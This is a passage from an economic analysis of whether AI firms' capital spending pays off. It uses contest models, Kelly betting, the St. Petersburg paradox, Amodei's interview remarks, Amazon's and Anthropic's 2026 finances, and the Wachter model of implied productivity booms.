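Two firms together earn 89% of the monopoly profit and four earn 64%, so each of the four gets 16%.

This result depends on how firms compete. If they sold identical models, could serve every customer and competed only on price, two firms would be enough to drive profits to zero. Amodei's version is more plausible while firms have to book computing power in advance and can't get enough. He also thinks models differ more from one another than cloud services do. If the industry overbuilt and data centers sat idle, a price war would become more likely.

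Patel objected that three leading firms already existed and weren't making a profit. Amodei replied that each model makes money, but the company loses money as long as every new model costs far more than the last. Anthropic has since reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter of 2026. This result covers one quarter at one company, but it fits Amodei's account better than it fits a monopoly or a price war.

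### Creating value and keeping it

Even a firm that leads for years may keep only a small part of what its technology is worth. Patel told Amodei that a company's margin is limited by how good the alternative is. Suppose a job costs $1,000 when a person does it and $10 when the leader's AI does it. With no competitor, the leader could charge almost $1,000. If another company's AI can do the job for $50, the leader can't charge much more than $50. The technology still saves society $990, but the leader keeps at most about $40 of that, and the customer gets the other $950, which economists call *consumer surplus*.

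Historically, customers have received nearly all of the gains from innovation. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001.

A 2.2% share could still support the $10 trillion prize, but only if AI created value equal to the world's entire wage bill. The prize assumes a profit of $1 trillion a year, and 2.2% of the world's $50 trillion in wages is $1.1 trillion. That share goes to all innovators together, so several firms might have to divide it. If AI created a tenth as much value, the same share would support a prize of only about $1.1 trillion.

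Owners of scarce things could also take a share. *Will all this AI investment pay off?* says that if a new company invented AGI and had to buy up everyone's chips to run it, the chips' current owners would make some money but probably not a lot. How much they made would depend on how scarce chips were at the time. The post also notes that land stays scarce when labor and capital become nearly free. More people want a townhouse in Manhattan than can have one, so landowners might get part of the gains.

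Governments could also take part of the gains. An ordinary tax on profits may not affect the decision to invest. At the American federal rate of 21%, the $10 trillion prize shrinks to $7.9 trillion, but a firm that can deduct its $90 billion loss from other taxable profits loses only $71.1 billion after tax, so the break-even probability stays at 4.5%. A special tax on the winner would raise that probability, because it would reduce the prize without reducing the loss from failure. If it took half the prize, the break-even probability would double to 9%.

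A government might also nationalize the winner, particularly if the technology mattered for national security. The US Constitution requires just compensation, but shareholders and officials could disagree widely about what a superintelligence is worth. If the winner faced a 50% chance of being nationalized for $1 trillion in compensation, the average prize would be $5.5 trillion and the break-even probability would be 8.2%. Governments have more reason to nationalize a sole winner, so dividing the market could increase the share of the gains that shareholders keep.

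Firms could also agree in advance to share the gains. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies commit to giving away part of any profit that is extremely large relative to the world economy. If a company promised half of all annual profit above $500 billion and then earned $1 trillion a year, it would keep $750 billion, and its break-even probability would rise from 4.5% to 6%. A company that thinks such profits very unlikely expects to lose little by signing, but it would give up the most in the outcome that justifies its spending.

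Anthropic already has a looser commitment. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's legal form requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. These arrangements don't set aside a particular share of the profits, but the directors could give some away without breaching their duties.

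### AI could succeed while a leading lab fails

In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith asks investors to separate AI's prospects from those of OpenAI, the company that made it famous. Yahoo led the early internet but didn't end up dominating it, and BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia lost the smartphone race. Smith had earlier raised OpenAI's high running costs, its dependence on other companies and the risk of commoditization with some of the company's current and former staff, who replied that none of this mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first.

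Their reply relies on the strongest form of the winner-take-all premise, in which a company with a lead of perhaps a single day wins everything and keeps it forever. Smith found this fanciful and doubted that Nvidia, Amazon or Microsoft would invest on that basis. Leads of several months haven't had anything like that effect so far. But AI has improved fairly gradually until now, and Smith's opponents expect a sudden jump, so past competition can't show whether they are right.

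A lab's failure would hurt some spenders much less than others. A cloud company that rents data centers to a failed lab can rent them to the lab that beat it, provided that demand for AI keeps growing, but it loses any money it put into the failed lab's shares. For a company like Amazon, "winning" may mean owning the computers that the eventual winner needs, which is easier than building the best model.

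### One winner, four winners or a tenth of the prize

In the worked example, a firm risks $90 billion for a 20% chance at $10 trillion, worth $2 trillion on average if transformative AI arrives. If four of the five contenders share the prize equally instead, the firm has an 80% chance of $2.5 trillion, which is also worth $2 trillion on average. In both cases, the firm breaks even if the probability that transformative AI arrives is 4.5%.

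If several firms share the gains, each winner collects less, but each firm is more likely to win. A firm that gives transformative AI a 5% chance has a 1% chance of collecting anything if there is one winner, and a 4% chance if there are four. If a single winner keeps only a tenth of the gains, its payoff drops to $1 trillion while its chance of winning stays at 20%, so its break-even probability rises to 45%.

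Sharing does reduce the incentive to outspend rivals. Tullock's contest, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending, can be extended to four equal prizes by filling the four places one at a time. Each remaining firm's chance of the next place is its share of what the remaining firms have spent. If one firm spends *x* and each of its four rivals spends *y*, the firm misses all four places with probability:

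4*y*/(*x* + 4*y*) × 3*y*/(*x* + 3*y*) × 2*y*/(*x* + 2*y*) × *y*/(*x* + *y*)

When everyone spends the same, this equals one fifth, and one more dollar raises the firm's chance of getting a place by 0.257/*y*. With a 10% success probability, a $2.5 trillion place has an expected value of $250 billion, so firms stop adding money when 0.257/*y* × $250 billion falls to $1. That happens when *y* is about $64 billion, compared with $160 billion when only one firm can win.

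The table adds a case in which four firms share the market but competition cuts their combined profit to 64% of a monopolist's, as in the Cournot example.

| Outcome | Chance of a payoff if transformative AI arrives | Payoff | Break-even probability | Each firm's spending at a 10% success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One winner takes $10 trillion | 20% | $10 trillion | 4.5% | $160 billion |
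| Four firms share $10 trillion | 80% | $2.5 trillion | 4.5% | $64 billion |
| Four firms share $6.4 trillion | 80% | $1.6 trillion | 7.0% | $41 billion |
| One winner keeps a tenth | 20% | $1 trillion | 45% | $16 billion |

The drop from $160 billion to $64 billion depends on the four shares being equal. If shares were proportional to spending, each firm would still spend $160 billion. The real AI market is probably in between, since a firm with more computing power can serve more customers but may not attract them if its model is weaker.

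The success probability an outsider would infer from a firm's spending depends on how many firms win and how much of the gains they keep. If one firm takes everything, a firm that risks $90 billion in this contest is acting as if the probability of success were 5.6%. That figure rises to 14% if four firms share the gains equally, and to 56% if a single winner keeps only a tenth of them.

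## Ruin, timing and prizes without limit

The break-even formula assumes that a firm should take any bet with a positive expected value. If the prize has no upper limit, that rule justifies spending any amount at any odds. It also leaves out the possibility that the firm will go bankrupt before the prize arrives.

### A prize big enough to justify anything

The firm in the worked example risked $90 billion, had a 20% win share, and needed a 4.5% chance of success to break even if the prize was $10 trillion. If the chance of success were one in a million, the firm would break even with a prize of $450 quadrillion, which is thousands of times what the world produces in a year. Because the formula puts no limit on the prize, any budget can be justified by assuming a large enough one, so the formula gives a board little reason to approve a particular budget.

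The problem dates to 1713, when the mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed a puzzle about a game in which Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. Peter pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if it happens on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Paul has a one-half chance of one ducat, a one-quarter chance of two and a one-eighth chance of four, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to his expected winnings. The number of tosses has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. Yet Nicolas observed that any reasonable person would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli offered a solution to the St. Petersburg academy in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), and mathematicians now call the puzzle the *St. Petersburg paradox*.

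Daniel Bernoulli proposed that an extra ducat is worth less to someone the more he already has. If the extra ducat's worth is inversely proportional to his wealth, the game is worth about three ducats to a man who owns ten, and about six to a man who owns a thousand. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had suggested limiting the prize in 1728. If Paul can never win more than 2^24 ducats, or almost 17 million, the game is worth only 13 ducats.

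Doubling Cramer's limit would add half a ducat to the game's expected value, because the chance of the largest payment halves whenever the payment doubles. In the AI formula, the probability stays fixed as the prize grows, so doubling the prize doubles the bet's expected value before costs. Keeping the probability fixed is a mistake if larger prizes are harder to collect, as they probably are.

The same trouble can arise with finite prizes. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill an inconceivable number of people by magic if refused. A few symbols can express a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, so the size of the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

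*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this into a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, who argued that the infinite reward of heaven makes belief in God a good bet. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is almost 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

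Pascal gives a better answer earlier in the dialogue. When the mugger offers him money, he puts the chance of getting 100 livres back at one in a thousand but the chance of getting 20,000 much lower, because he doubts the man has that much. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. Both replies apply to the largest estimates of the AI prize.

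Firms have a stronger defense: their prizes are bounded and their probabilities aren't minute. Suppose one firm collected the world's entire wage bill of $50 trillion every year, forever. At a 10% required return, that prize would be worth $500 trillion, and the firm in the worked example would break even at a success probability of 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. Even that prize wouldn't justify the spending if the probability were anywhere near one in 10 quadrillion. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misapply the term to cases in which the stakes are high but the probability isn't tiny. A board that gives transformative AI a 5% chance is in that position, so comparing it to Pascal is unfair. But its break-even probability could still be anywhere from 0.09% to 45%, depending on the prize it assumes.

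### How much of its wealth a firm should bet

Bernoulli's second objection applies even when the prize is modest. Suppose a very poor man has a lottery ticket with even odds of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. Someone who risks his whole fortune "acts like a simpleton", however large the possible gain. The same AI bet could therefore make sense for Alphabet but be foolish for a start-up.

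Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how much a gambler should bet if he receives tips over an unreliable wire and can reinvest his winnings. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time and every bet pays even money. If the gambler stakes everything on each of ten bets, he ends up with 6.2 times his starting money on average, and no other strategy has a higher average. But he has a 99.4% chance of going broke.

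Kelly's gambler instead maximizes the long-run growth rate of his money. Let *p* be his chance of winning a bet and *b* the net odds, meaning the profit on each dollar staked if he wins. If he stakes a fraction *f* of his wealth, a win multiplies his wealth by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets, his wealth grows at an average rate of:

*p* log(1 + *bf*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

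This is highest when a slightly larger stake would add as much growth from wins as it takes away through losses:

*pb* / (1 + *bf*) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives the *Kelly stake*:

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*) / *b*

With even money and a 60% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20% of his wealth. With a 5% chance and odds of 100 to 1, he should stake about 4%. At 1,000 to 1, the stake rises only to 4.9%, and it never exceeds 5% however large the prize, because he still loses 19 bets in 20 and needs money left for the one he wins.

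If firms bet this way, their spending would imply a minimum for the chance of winning they believe they have. Take a firm worth $3 trillion, a little less than Alphabet was worth at the end of October 2026. The $90 billion at risk in the worked example is 3% of its value, so a Kelly bettor would stake that much only if it believed its chance of winning was above 3%, whatever the size of the prize. With a win share of 20%, the success probability would have to be above 15%.

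That limit is too strict for a contest, because Kelly's gambler stakes more to get a bigger payout at the same odds, while an AI firm spends more to get a better chance at the same prize. The next table uses Tullock's contest to show the success probability at which $90 billion is the right amount for each of five firms to risk. The second column is for firms that care only about their average payoff. The third is for firms worth $3 trillion that maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly's gambler does.

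| Prize | Firm that cares about the average | Firm that cares about the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 56% | 63% |
| $10 trillion | 5.6% | 13% |
| $50 trillion | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| $1 quadrillion | 0.06% | 3.3% |

Raising the prize from $10 trillion to $1 quadrillion divides the required probability by 100 for the first kind of firm, but only by about four for the second, more cautious kind. For a cautious firm, assuming a larger prize is therefore not enough to justify a large budget.

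### Why a firm might bet more, or less

The economist Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule is best only for people who value money logarithmically. Ziemba (2016) defended the rule in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, but agreed with him on this point and that the rule can lead to heavy losses. In a simulation Ziemba reported, a bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. Across 1,000 runs with Kelly stakes, the median result was $17,269 and the worst was $18. With half the Kelly stake, the median fell to $8,043 and the worst result rose to $145. A firm that could not tolerate a 98% loss, as in the worst Kelly run, would bet less than the full Kelly stake.

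The rule also assumes a long series of bets, but the race to transformative AI may happen only once. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with being rich.

Other considerations favor larger bets, most importantly that a firm's shareholders usually own many other things. If a pension fund has 3% of its money in a company that risks 3% of its value on AI, less than a thousandth of the fund's savings is at risk. The fund would therefore want the company to come close to maximizing expected value, unless failure would also damage the rest of the business.

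Bernoulli showed how spreading a risk has this effect, using the example of a merchant who has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 ducats abroad. One ship in ten sinks on the way. By Bernoulli's rule, the goods are worth 6,751 ducats to the merchant if he sends them on one ship and 7,033 if he divides them between two. As he spreads them over more ships, their value to him approaches their expected value of 7,200 ducats.

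The calculation works because the ships sink independently. In a blog post from August 2026, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that AI investments don't fail independently. Chipmakers invest in labs that buy their chips through cloud companies, which the chipmakers also back, so dozens of apparently separate bets are close to being a single bet. Each company may size its own bet sensibly while together they bet too much. Goertzel builds decentralized AI systems as an alternative to big companies' systems and says this biases him, but the point about correlation holds regardless. An investor who owns all five contenders doesn't have to guess which one will win, but still loses money if AI disappoints.

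Salvage value also allows a larger budget, because the Kelly stake limits what a firm can lose, which may be much less than what it spends. If the firm in the example could recover 80% of its $150 billion, only $30 billion would be at risk, or 1% of its value. The minimum success probability under the simple Kelly rule would then drop from 15% to 5%. If ordinary customers would repay the whole outlay, there would be no minimum.

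Kelly described the exception that best fits a start-up. Suppose the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but won't let him reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected value, because losing it doesn't reduce what he can bet next week. A lab that can raise new money every year is in a similar position as long as its investors keep funding it, but they are most likely to stop after a loss.

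### Right about AI, wrong about the year

A bettor who follows Kelly's rule with only his own money never loses all of it, as Ziemba pointed out, but one who borrows can. Goertzel gives the recent example of Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner that had reportedly borrowed heavily to bet on AI infrastructure. In late July 2026 its assets shrank from $45 billion to about $10 billion within days, and it had to sell all its publicly traded holdings, even though its prediction about AI may still turn out to be correct.

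A company that signs long contracts for computing power takes a similar risk, because it owes the money whether or not its revenue arrives on time. This was Amodei's main reason for restraint when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. Amodei was nearly certain that his "country of geniuses" would arrive within ten years, and he had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take only one to two years, or perhaps three. Patel asked why someone who believed this would boast of buying computing power more responsibly than his competitors.

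Amodei answered with the example of his own company, Anthropic, whose revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so the company would have to order the capacity well in advance, committing to $1 trillion a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. The table compares the first year's bill with revenue under the cases he mentioned.

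| Growth from $10 billion | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Gap between revenue and the $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Slightly less than tenfold | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Even in the second case, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". His caution is consistent with the Kelly formula, under which a bettor should stake everything only when certain to win. A $5 trillion commitment was many times everything Anthropic had, and a 50% chance of powerful AI within two years is far from certainty, particularly as he thought the revenue might come years after the technology.

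Patel objected that a real country of geniuses would be worth the money even if customers were slow to use it. The geniuses could start companies or do AI research, he said, if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want them. He would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run them. Amodei replied that drugs would still need clinical trials, manufacturing and approval, which take time even if AI speeds them up. On AI research, he again cited diminishing returns and the risk of going bankrupt first.

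Patel then argued that anyone who expected such AI in one to three years should want $10 trillion of computing power by 2029. Amodei said the industry was on roughly that path. He estimated that it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that every year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. His reply answers Patel's objection for the industry but only partly for Anthropic, whose share of the total he wouldn't disclose.

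Patel said that Amodei's plans would also suit someone who thought trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away. "That's just not my view," Amodei answered, and predicted that revenue would reach that level before 2030. Both could be right, since a firm that fears bankruptcy may choose the same budget as one that doubts the technology.

The weakest part of Amodei's argument is the assumption that nobody would rescue a company whose revenue was only a year late. Lenders as confident as he was would lend the company enough to last until it was earning $1 trillion a year. But it would need about $900 billion, more than five times Amazon's long-term debt in September 2026, and few lenders would risk that much on someone else's forecast.

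Goertzel thinks the whole industry could end up "solvent in present value, illiquid at the gate". In his middle scenario, AI revenue is about $100 billion in 2026, doubles every 18 to 24 months, and passes $1 trillion a year between 2031 and 2033. But the companies must refinance much of their debt between 2028 and 2030, when revenue is only $300 billion to $500 billion, so they would run out of cash even though the forecast was right. The starting figure looks low, since Anthropic's revenue alone was running at $67 billion a year by the third quarter. Faster growth would reduce the shortfall or eliminate it before the debt has to be refinanced.

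Bankruptcy matters even to a firm that cares only about its average payoff, because a firm that has collapsed can't collect the prize. Suppose the $150 billion outlay in the worked example would ruin the firm if revenue came a year late, and that there is an even chance of such a delay. The firm's win share would then fall from 20% to 10%, which would double its break-even probability from 4.5% to 9%. Spending more can improve a firm's chance of winning, as Patel said, but past some point it can also lower that chance.

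Amodei suspected that some competitors had "not written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it "sounds cool", though he had an interest in making rivals look careless. These rivals were also much larger companies, and Amazon could survive mistakes that would have destroyed Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) compared Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American data centers with Amazon's plan at the time to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone.

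### The giants' cash and the labs' commitments

Amazon's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 show how quickly even a very large company can use up its cash. Its free cash flow over twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, mostly because of the last three. According to a Chinese-language report by 董, *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*, free cash flow for the quarter was minus $33.5 billion, when analysts had expected minus $7.7 billion. In nine months, Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion to $173.1 billion and its cash fell from $86.8 billion to $55.8 billion.

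Yet Amazon also reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the quarter and its highest operating margin on record. Cash flow and profit differ because Amazon pays for a data center when it builds it, while accountants spread the cost over several years, so some of the cost has not yet been deducted from profit. Even so, Amazon's interest payments of $1.7 billion took about 6% of its operating income. At the third quarter's rate, it would earn back the $90 billion loss in the worked example in less than ten months.

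Bankruptcy is therefore a remote danger for Amazon, but the company can't keep increasing its spending without outside money. 董 reports that investors expected it to spend $320 billion to $375 billion in 2027. Its operations brought in about $42 billion in the third quarter, or $170 billion a year at that rate. Unless that amount grows quickly, Amazon would have to find another $150 billion or more that year.

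Shareholders reacted before lenders did. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it announced its results, which D'Innocenzio attributed partly to worries about the cash it was burning. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day. Chittum called it the worst trading day in the company's history and put the loss at $500 billion, which implies Alphabet was still worth about $3.4 trillion.

AI spending doesn't fully explain these falls. Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but its search revenue grew by 12% when analysts expected 15%, and investors feared that AI was taking business away from search. Microsoft was also spending heavily, but its shares rose about 4% after it beat forecasts for revenue and profit. Investors seem to have tolerated the spending where the rest of the business did well. A fall in the share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling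 shares, but it doesn't force the company to stop building, especially when its founders control the votes.

The labs have less room for error because they have no large older business to pay for a mistake. In October 2026, Anthropic had plenty of cash but had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Mowshowitz calculated from its stock market filing that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. The commitment is about a sixth of the $5 trillion Amodei had refused to consider in February, but it is six times the company's cash and equal to about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

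The commitments run over several years and pay for capacity that Anthropic can sell, so they are less dangerous than a debt of the same size. The danger is that Anthropic has to pay for the computing power although its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Its revenue in 2026 shows how hard the timing is to judge. By the third quarter, sales were running at $67 billion a year, well ahead of the roughly $42 billion that tenfold growth would have produced by then. That figure alone might suggest that Amodei had been too cautious, but growth during the quarter had slowed to about 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach a little over $500 billion a year by the end of 2027, and a company that had ordered $1 trillion of computing power a year could pay for only about half of it.

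## Estimating beliefs from capital spending: the Wachter model

A company that orders data centers years before they bring in revenue must have some view of what they will earn. The most explicit attempt so far to infer that view from the size of the orders is by Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and her brother Jonathan, who works at the investment firm Point72. They concluded in June 2026 that the spending makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

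That figure is the size of a boom the firms supposedly treat as a fact. It isn't a probability, and the paper's two probabilities don't come from the capital spending.

### Productivity, capital and the chance of a boom

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in the AI sector, *Y*, depends on productivity, *z*, and capital, *K*:

*Y* = *z*^(1−*a*) × *K*^*a*

The capital share, *a*, is one third. Doubling the sector's capital alone raises output by 26%, while doubling productivity alone raises it by 59%. Doubling both doubles output.

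In most years productivity doesn't change, but each year there is a probability *p* of a boom that multiplies it by *e*^*x*, where *x* is the log size of the boom. A boom with *x* = 0.99 multiplies productivity by 2.69.

Firms choose their capital before they know whether a boom is coming. They keep adding to it until they expect the last dollar to earn just enough to cover investors' required return, *r*, and wear and obsolescence, *d*. With *r* at 15% and *d* at 25%, that is 40 cents a year.

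If no boom comes, the last dollar earns what it did before. A boom multiplies its earnings by *e*^((1−*a*)*x*). The average of the two cases is the *boom option value*:

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *e*^((1−*a*)*x*)

The best capital stock is then:

*K* = *z* × [*a* × boom option value / (*r* + *d*)]^(1/(1−*a*))

A firm can want more capital because its productivity has already risen, which increases *z*, or because it thinks a boom has become more likely, which increases the option value. Suppose a 2.69-fold boom has happened and the firm expects no others. If its capital hasn't changed, the last dollar of it now earns 77 cents instead of 40. Each new data center lowers that return, which gets back to 40 cents when the firm has 2.69 times its old capital.

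### From $2,452 billion to 2.69

To apply the rule, Wachter and Wachter needed to know the five firms' capital stock before the boom. The firms spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, that spending is just enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion.

They then added up the spending from 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion, and assumed that it was a response to a boom that had already happened. In their simplest version, the firms build everything they want in the first year and afterward only replace what wears out. The total has three parts:

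- $155 billion to replace the old stock's wear in the first year
- $1,047 billion to expand the stock from $620 billion to $1,667 billion
- $1,250 billion to replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.

Solving for the boom gives:

*e*^*x* = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69

The required return doesn't appear in this formula because it affects the capital stock equally before and after the boom. This helps because nobody knows what return the firms demand from AI projects. But if the required return fell from 15% to 10%, the firms would want 22% more capital even without a boom, and the estimate would drop to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, gone up.

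Other inputs matter more. Three quarters of the $2,452 billion was still a forecast when the paper was written. The table shows how the estimate changes with different inputs. The figures for slower wear and a later buildup come from the paper, and the rest come from putting other numbers into the same formula.

| Change to the calculation | Productivity multiple |
|---|---|
| None | 2.69 |
| October 2026 guidance for the four largest spenders | 2.73 |
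| Spending through 2026 only | 2.0 |
| Equipment loses 15% of its value a year instead of 25% | 2.2 |
| xAI and smaller data center companies included | 2.9 |
| Most of the expansion comes late in the period | 3.4–5.0 |
| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI and continued unchanged | 4.4 |

The October guidance hardly matters, because Wachter and Wachter assumed $690 billion in capital spending for the four firms in 2026, and the midpoint of Fitzgerald's range is $730 billion.

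The published figure is probably too low, because the result depends heavily on when the firms bought their equipment. Their spending has risen every year rather than all coming in 2024, so much of the equipment is new and hasn't had time to wear out. Starting with $620 billion and tracking purchases and wear year by year gives $2,162 billion of capital at the end of 2027, or 3.5 times the original stock.

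Assuming a slower depreciation rate of 15%, which combines buildings that last twenty years with chips that last five, lowers the estimate from 2.69 to 2.2. Wachter and Wachter report the lower figure but don't adopt it, because they regard the boom as a real change in productivity that shouldn't depend on accounting conventions. That is a weak reason for keeping 2.69, which also depends on an assumed depreciation rate.

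### How big a boom of 2.69 would be

Even taken at face value, the estimate doesn't imply that the firms expect transformative AI. The boom applies only to the AI sector, which produced about 3% of American output before the boom. By 2030 that share would rise to 8%, and GDP would be about 5% higher than without AI. In a June conference call, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth, and the Economics* (2026), Jessica Wachter compared this with the information technology boom of the 1990s.

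She also said that to justify the spending, the firms' productivity would have to reach 2.7 times its old level by 2030, with earnings rising by roughly the same factor. She considered such growth rare for companies that large but not unprecedented.

The paper's more dramatic results require further booms of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assumed a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030. With one extra boom, which they call the "transformative" scenario, GDP would rise by 20% instead of 5%. With two, the "singularity" scenario, it would rise by 58%.

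### Where the probabilities come from

The 50% is an assumption. Jessica Wachter said on the call that "nobody knows" and that a coin flip is the best way to model not knowing. The paper adds that a yes-or-no event is most uncertain when its probability is 50%.

This reasoning depends on how long a period each coin flip covers. One flip per year gives a 75% chance of at least one more boom within two years, which is a fairly confident forecast. A single flip for the whole two years gives a 50% chance, equivalent to 29% per year. The next table shows both cases, along with a yearly chance of 10%.

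| Further booms by 2030 | At 50% a year | At 29% a year | At 10% a year | Added to GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 81% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 41% | 18% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 9% | 1% | 58% |

The investment data can't be used to choose among these columns. In the model, the higher chance begins in 2028 and firms don't anticipate it, so it has no effect on what they spend from 2024 to 2027. Wachter and Wachter say that their estimate of the boom doesn't depend on the 50%. Readers who prefer another number can enter it in Wachter's *AI transition calculator*, a spreadsheet that accompanies the paper.

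For the years after 2030, the Wachter model uses a 4% annual probability of a boom, estimated from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 sold for about 94 times its dividends, a yield of about 1%. If investors want a return of 8% a year after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Each boom adds 169% to productivity, so an annual probability of 7/169, or about 4%, produces that growth on average.

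This calculation again depends on the assumed size of the boom. If booms were 33-fold, the same share prices would imply only a 0.2% chance of a boom each year. The calculation also attributes the growth that investors expect from 500 large companies of every kind to the AI sector. And dividends understate what companies pay out, because many also buy back their own shares. If buybacks raised the total payout to 3% of the share price, the implied probability would fall below 3%.

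### Four beliefs that fit the same spending

The possibility of another boom can have a large effect on investment. In the paper's figures, when the chance of one rises from zero to 50% in 2028, the capital that firms want increases from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, even though productivity hasn't changed.

In another possible case, no boom has happened yet, and the firms have been building only because one might come. Wachter and Wachter don't work out this case, but their rule is enough to do so. We can treat the whole buildout as preparation for a single event that either happens or doesn't. Productivity is unchanged in this case, so the boom option value alone has to account for the 2.69-fold rise in desired capital.

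With a capital share of one third, desired capital rises with the option value to the power 1.5. The option value must therefore be:

2.69^(2/3) = 1.934

Write *m* for the size of the boom as a multiple, so that *m* = *e*^*x*. Setting the option value equal to 1.934 gives:

(1 − *p*) + *p* × *m*^(2/3) = 1.934

Subtracting 1 from both sides leaves:

*p* × (*m*^(2/3) − 1) = 0.934

and solving for the boom gives:

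*m* = (1 + 0.934/*p*)^1.5

If the chance is 10%, then 0.934/0.1 is 9.34. Adding 1 gives 10.34, and 10.34 to the power 1.5 is about 33.

| Chance of the boom | Productivity multiple if it comes | Rise in what the last dollar earns if it comes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | 93% |
| 50% | 4.9 | 187% |
| 10% | 33 | 934% |
| 2% | 330 | 4,670% |

A firm with any of these beliefs would want the same $1,667 billion of capital. In every row, the first column multiplied by the last comes to 93%. As in Tullock's contest, the spending can be used to estimate only the product of a probability and a payoff.

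The firm in the 10% row would probably regret its purchase. Without a boom, the last dollar it invested would earn 21 cents a year, less than the 25 cents lost to wear. With a boom, that dollar would earn $2.14. Weighted by probability, the average is the required 40 cents. The model assumes that if no boom comes, the firm can shrink by selling equipment for what it cost, less wear. If it could recover less than that, the boom would have to be larger or more likely to justify the same spending.

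As a boom becomes less likely, the size needed to justify the investment eventually rises faster than the probability falls. Cutting the probability from 100% to 50% raises the required boom from 2.7-fold to 4.9-fold, which is less than double, but a further fivefold cut, to 10%, raises it almost sevenfold. This is because firms have to install capital in advance, and a fixed stock of capital can exploit only part of a very large boom. For the same reason, uncertainty about the size of the boom reduces the amount firms want to build, so Jensen's inequality works against betting on a small chance of a very large boom.

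None of the three uncertain prospects could recur every year indefinitely, because a firm's value in the model is finite only if its expected growth is below the 15% return its investors require. A 10% chance each year of a 33-fold boom would more than quadruple expected productivity every year. Even for 2.69-fold booms, a permanent chance would have to stay below about 9% a year, which is why the assumed 50% chance lasts only two years.

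A 33-fold boom is smaller than some of the industry's own forecasts. Wachter and Wachter estimate the output of Amodei's "country of geniuses" by treating it as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. The AI sector produced roughly $0.87 trillion before the boom, so this would be about a 60-fold increase. By the formula above, a firm that gave this increase a 6.5% chance would want as much capital as one that was certain of a 2.7-fold boom.

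That comparison assumes the AI companies collect the whole $52 trillion. If they collected a tenth of it, the increase would be sixfold and the required probability would rise to 41%.

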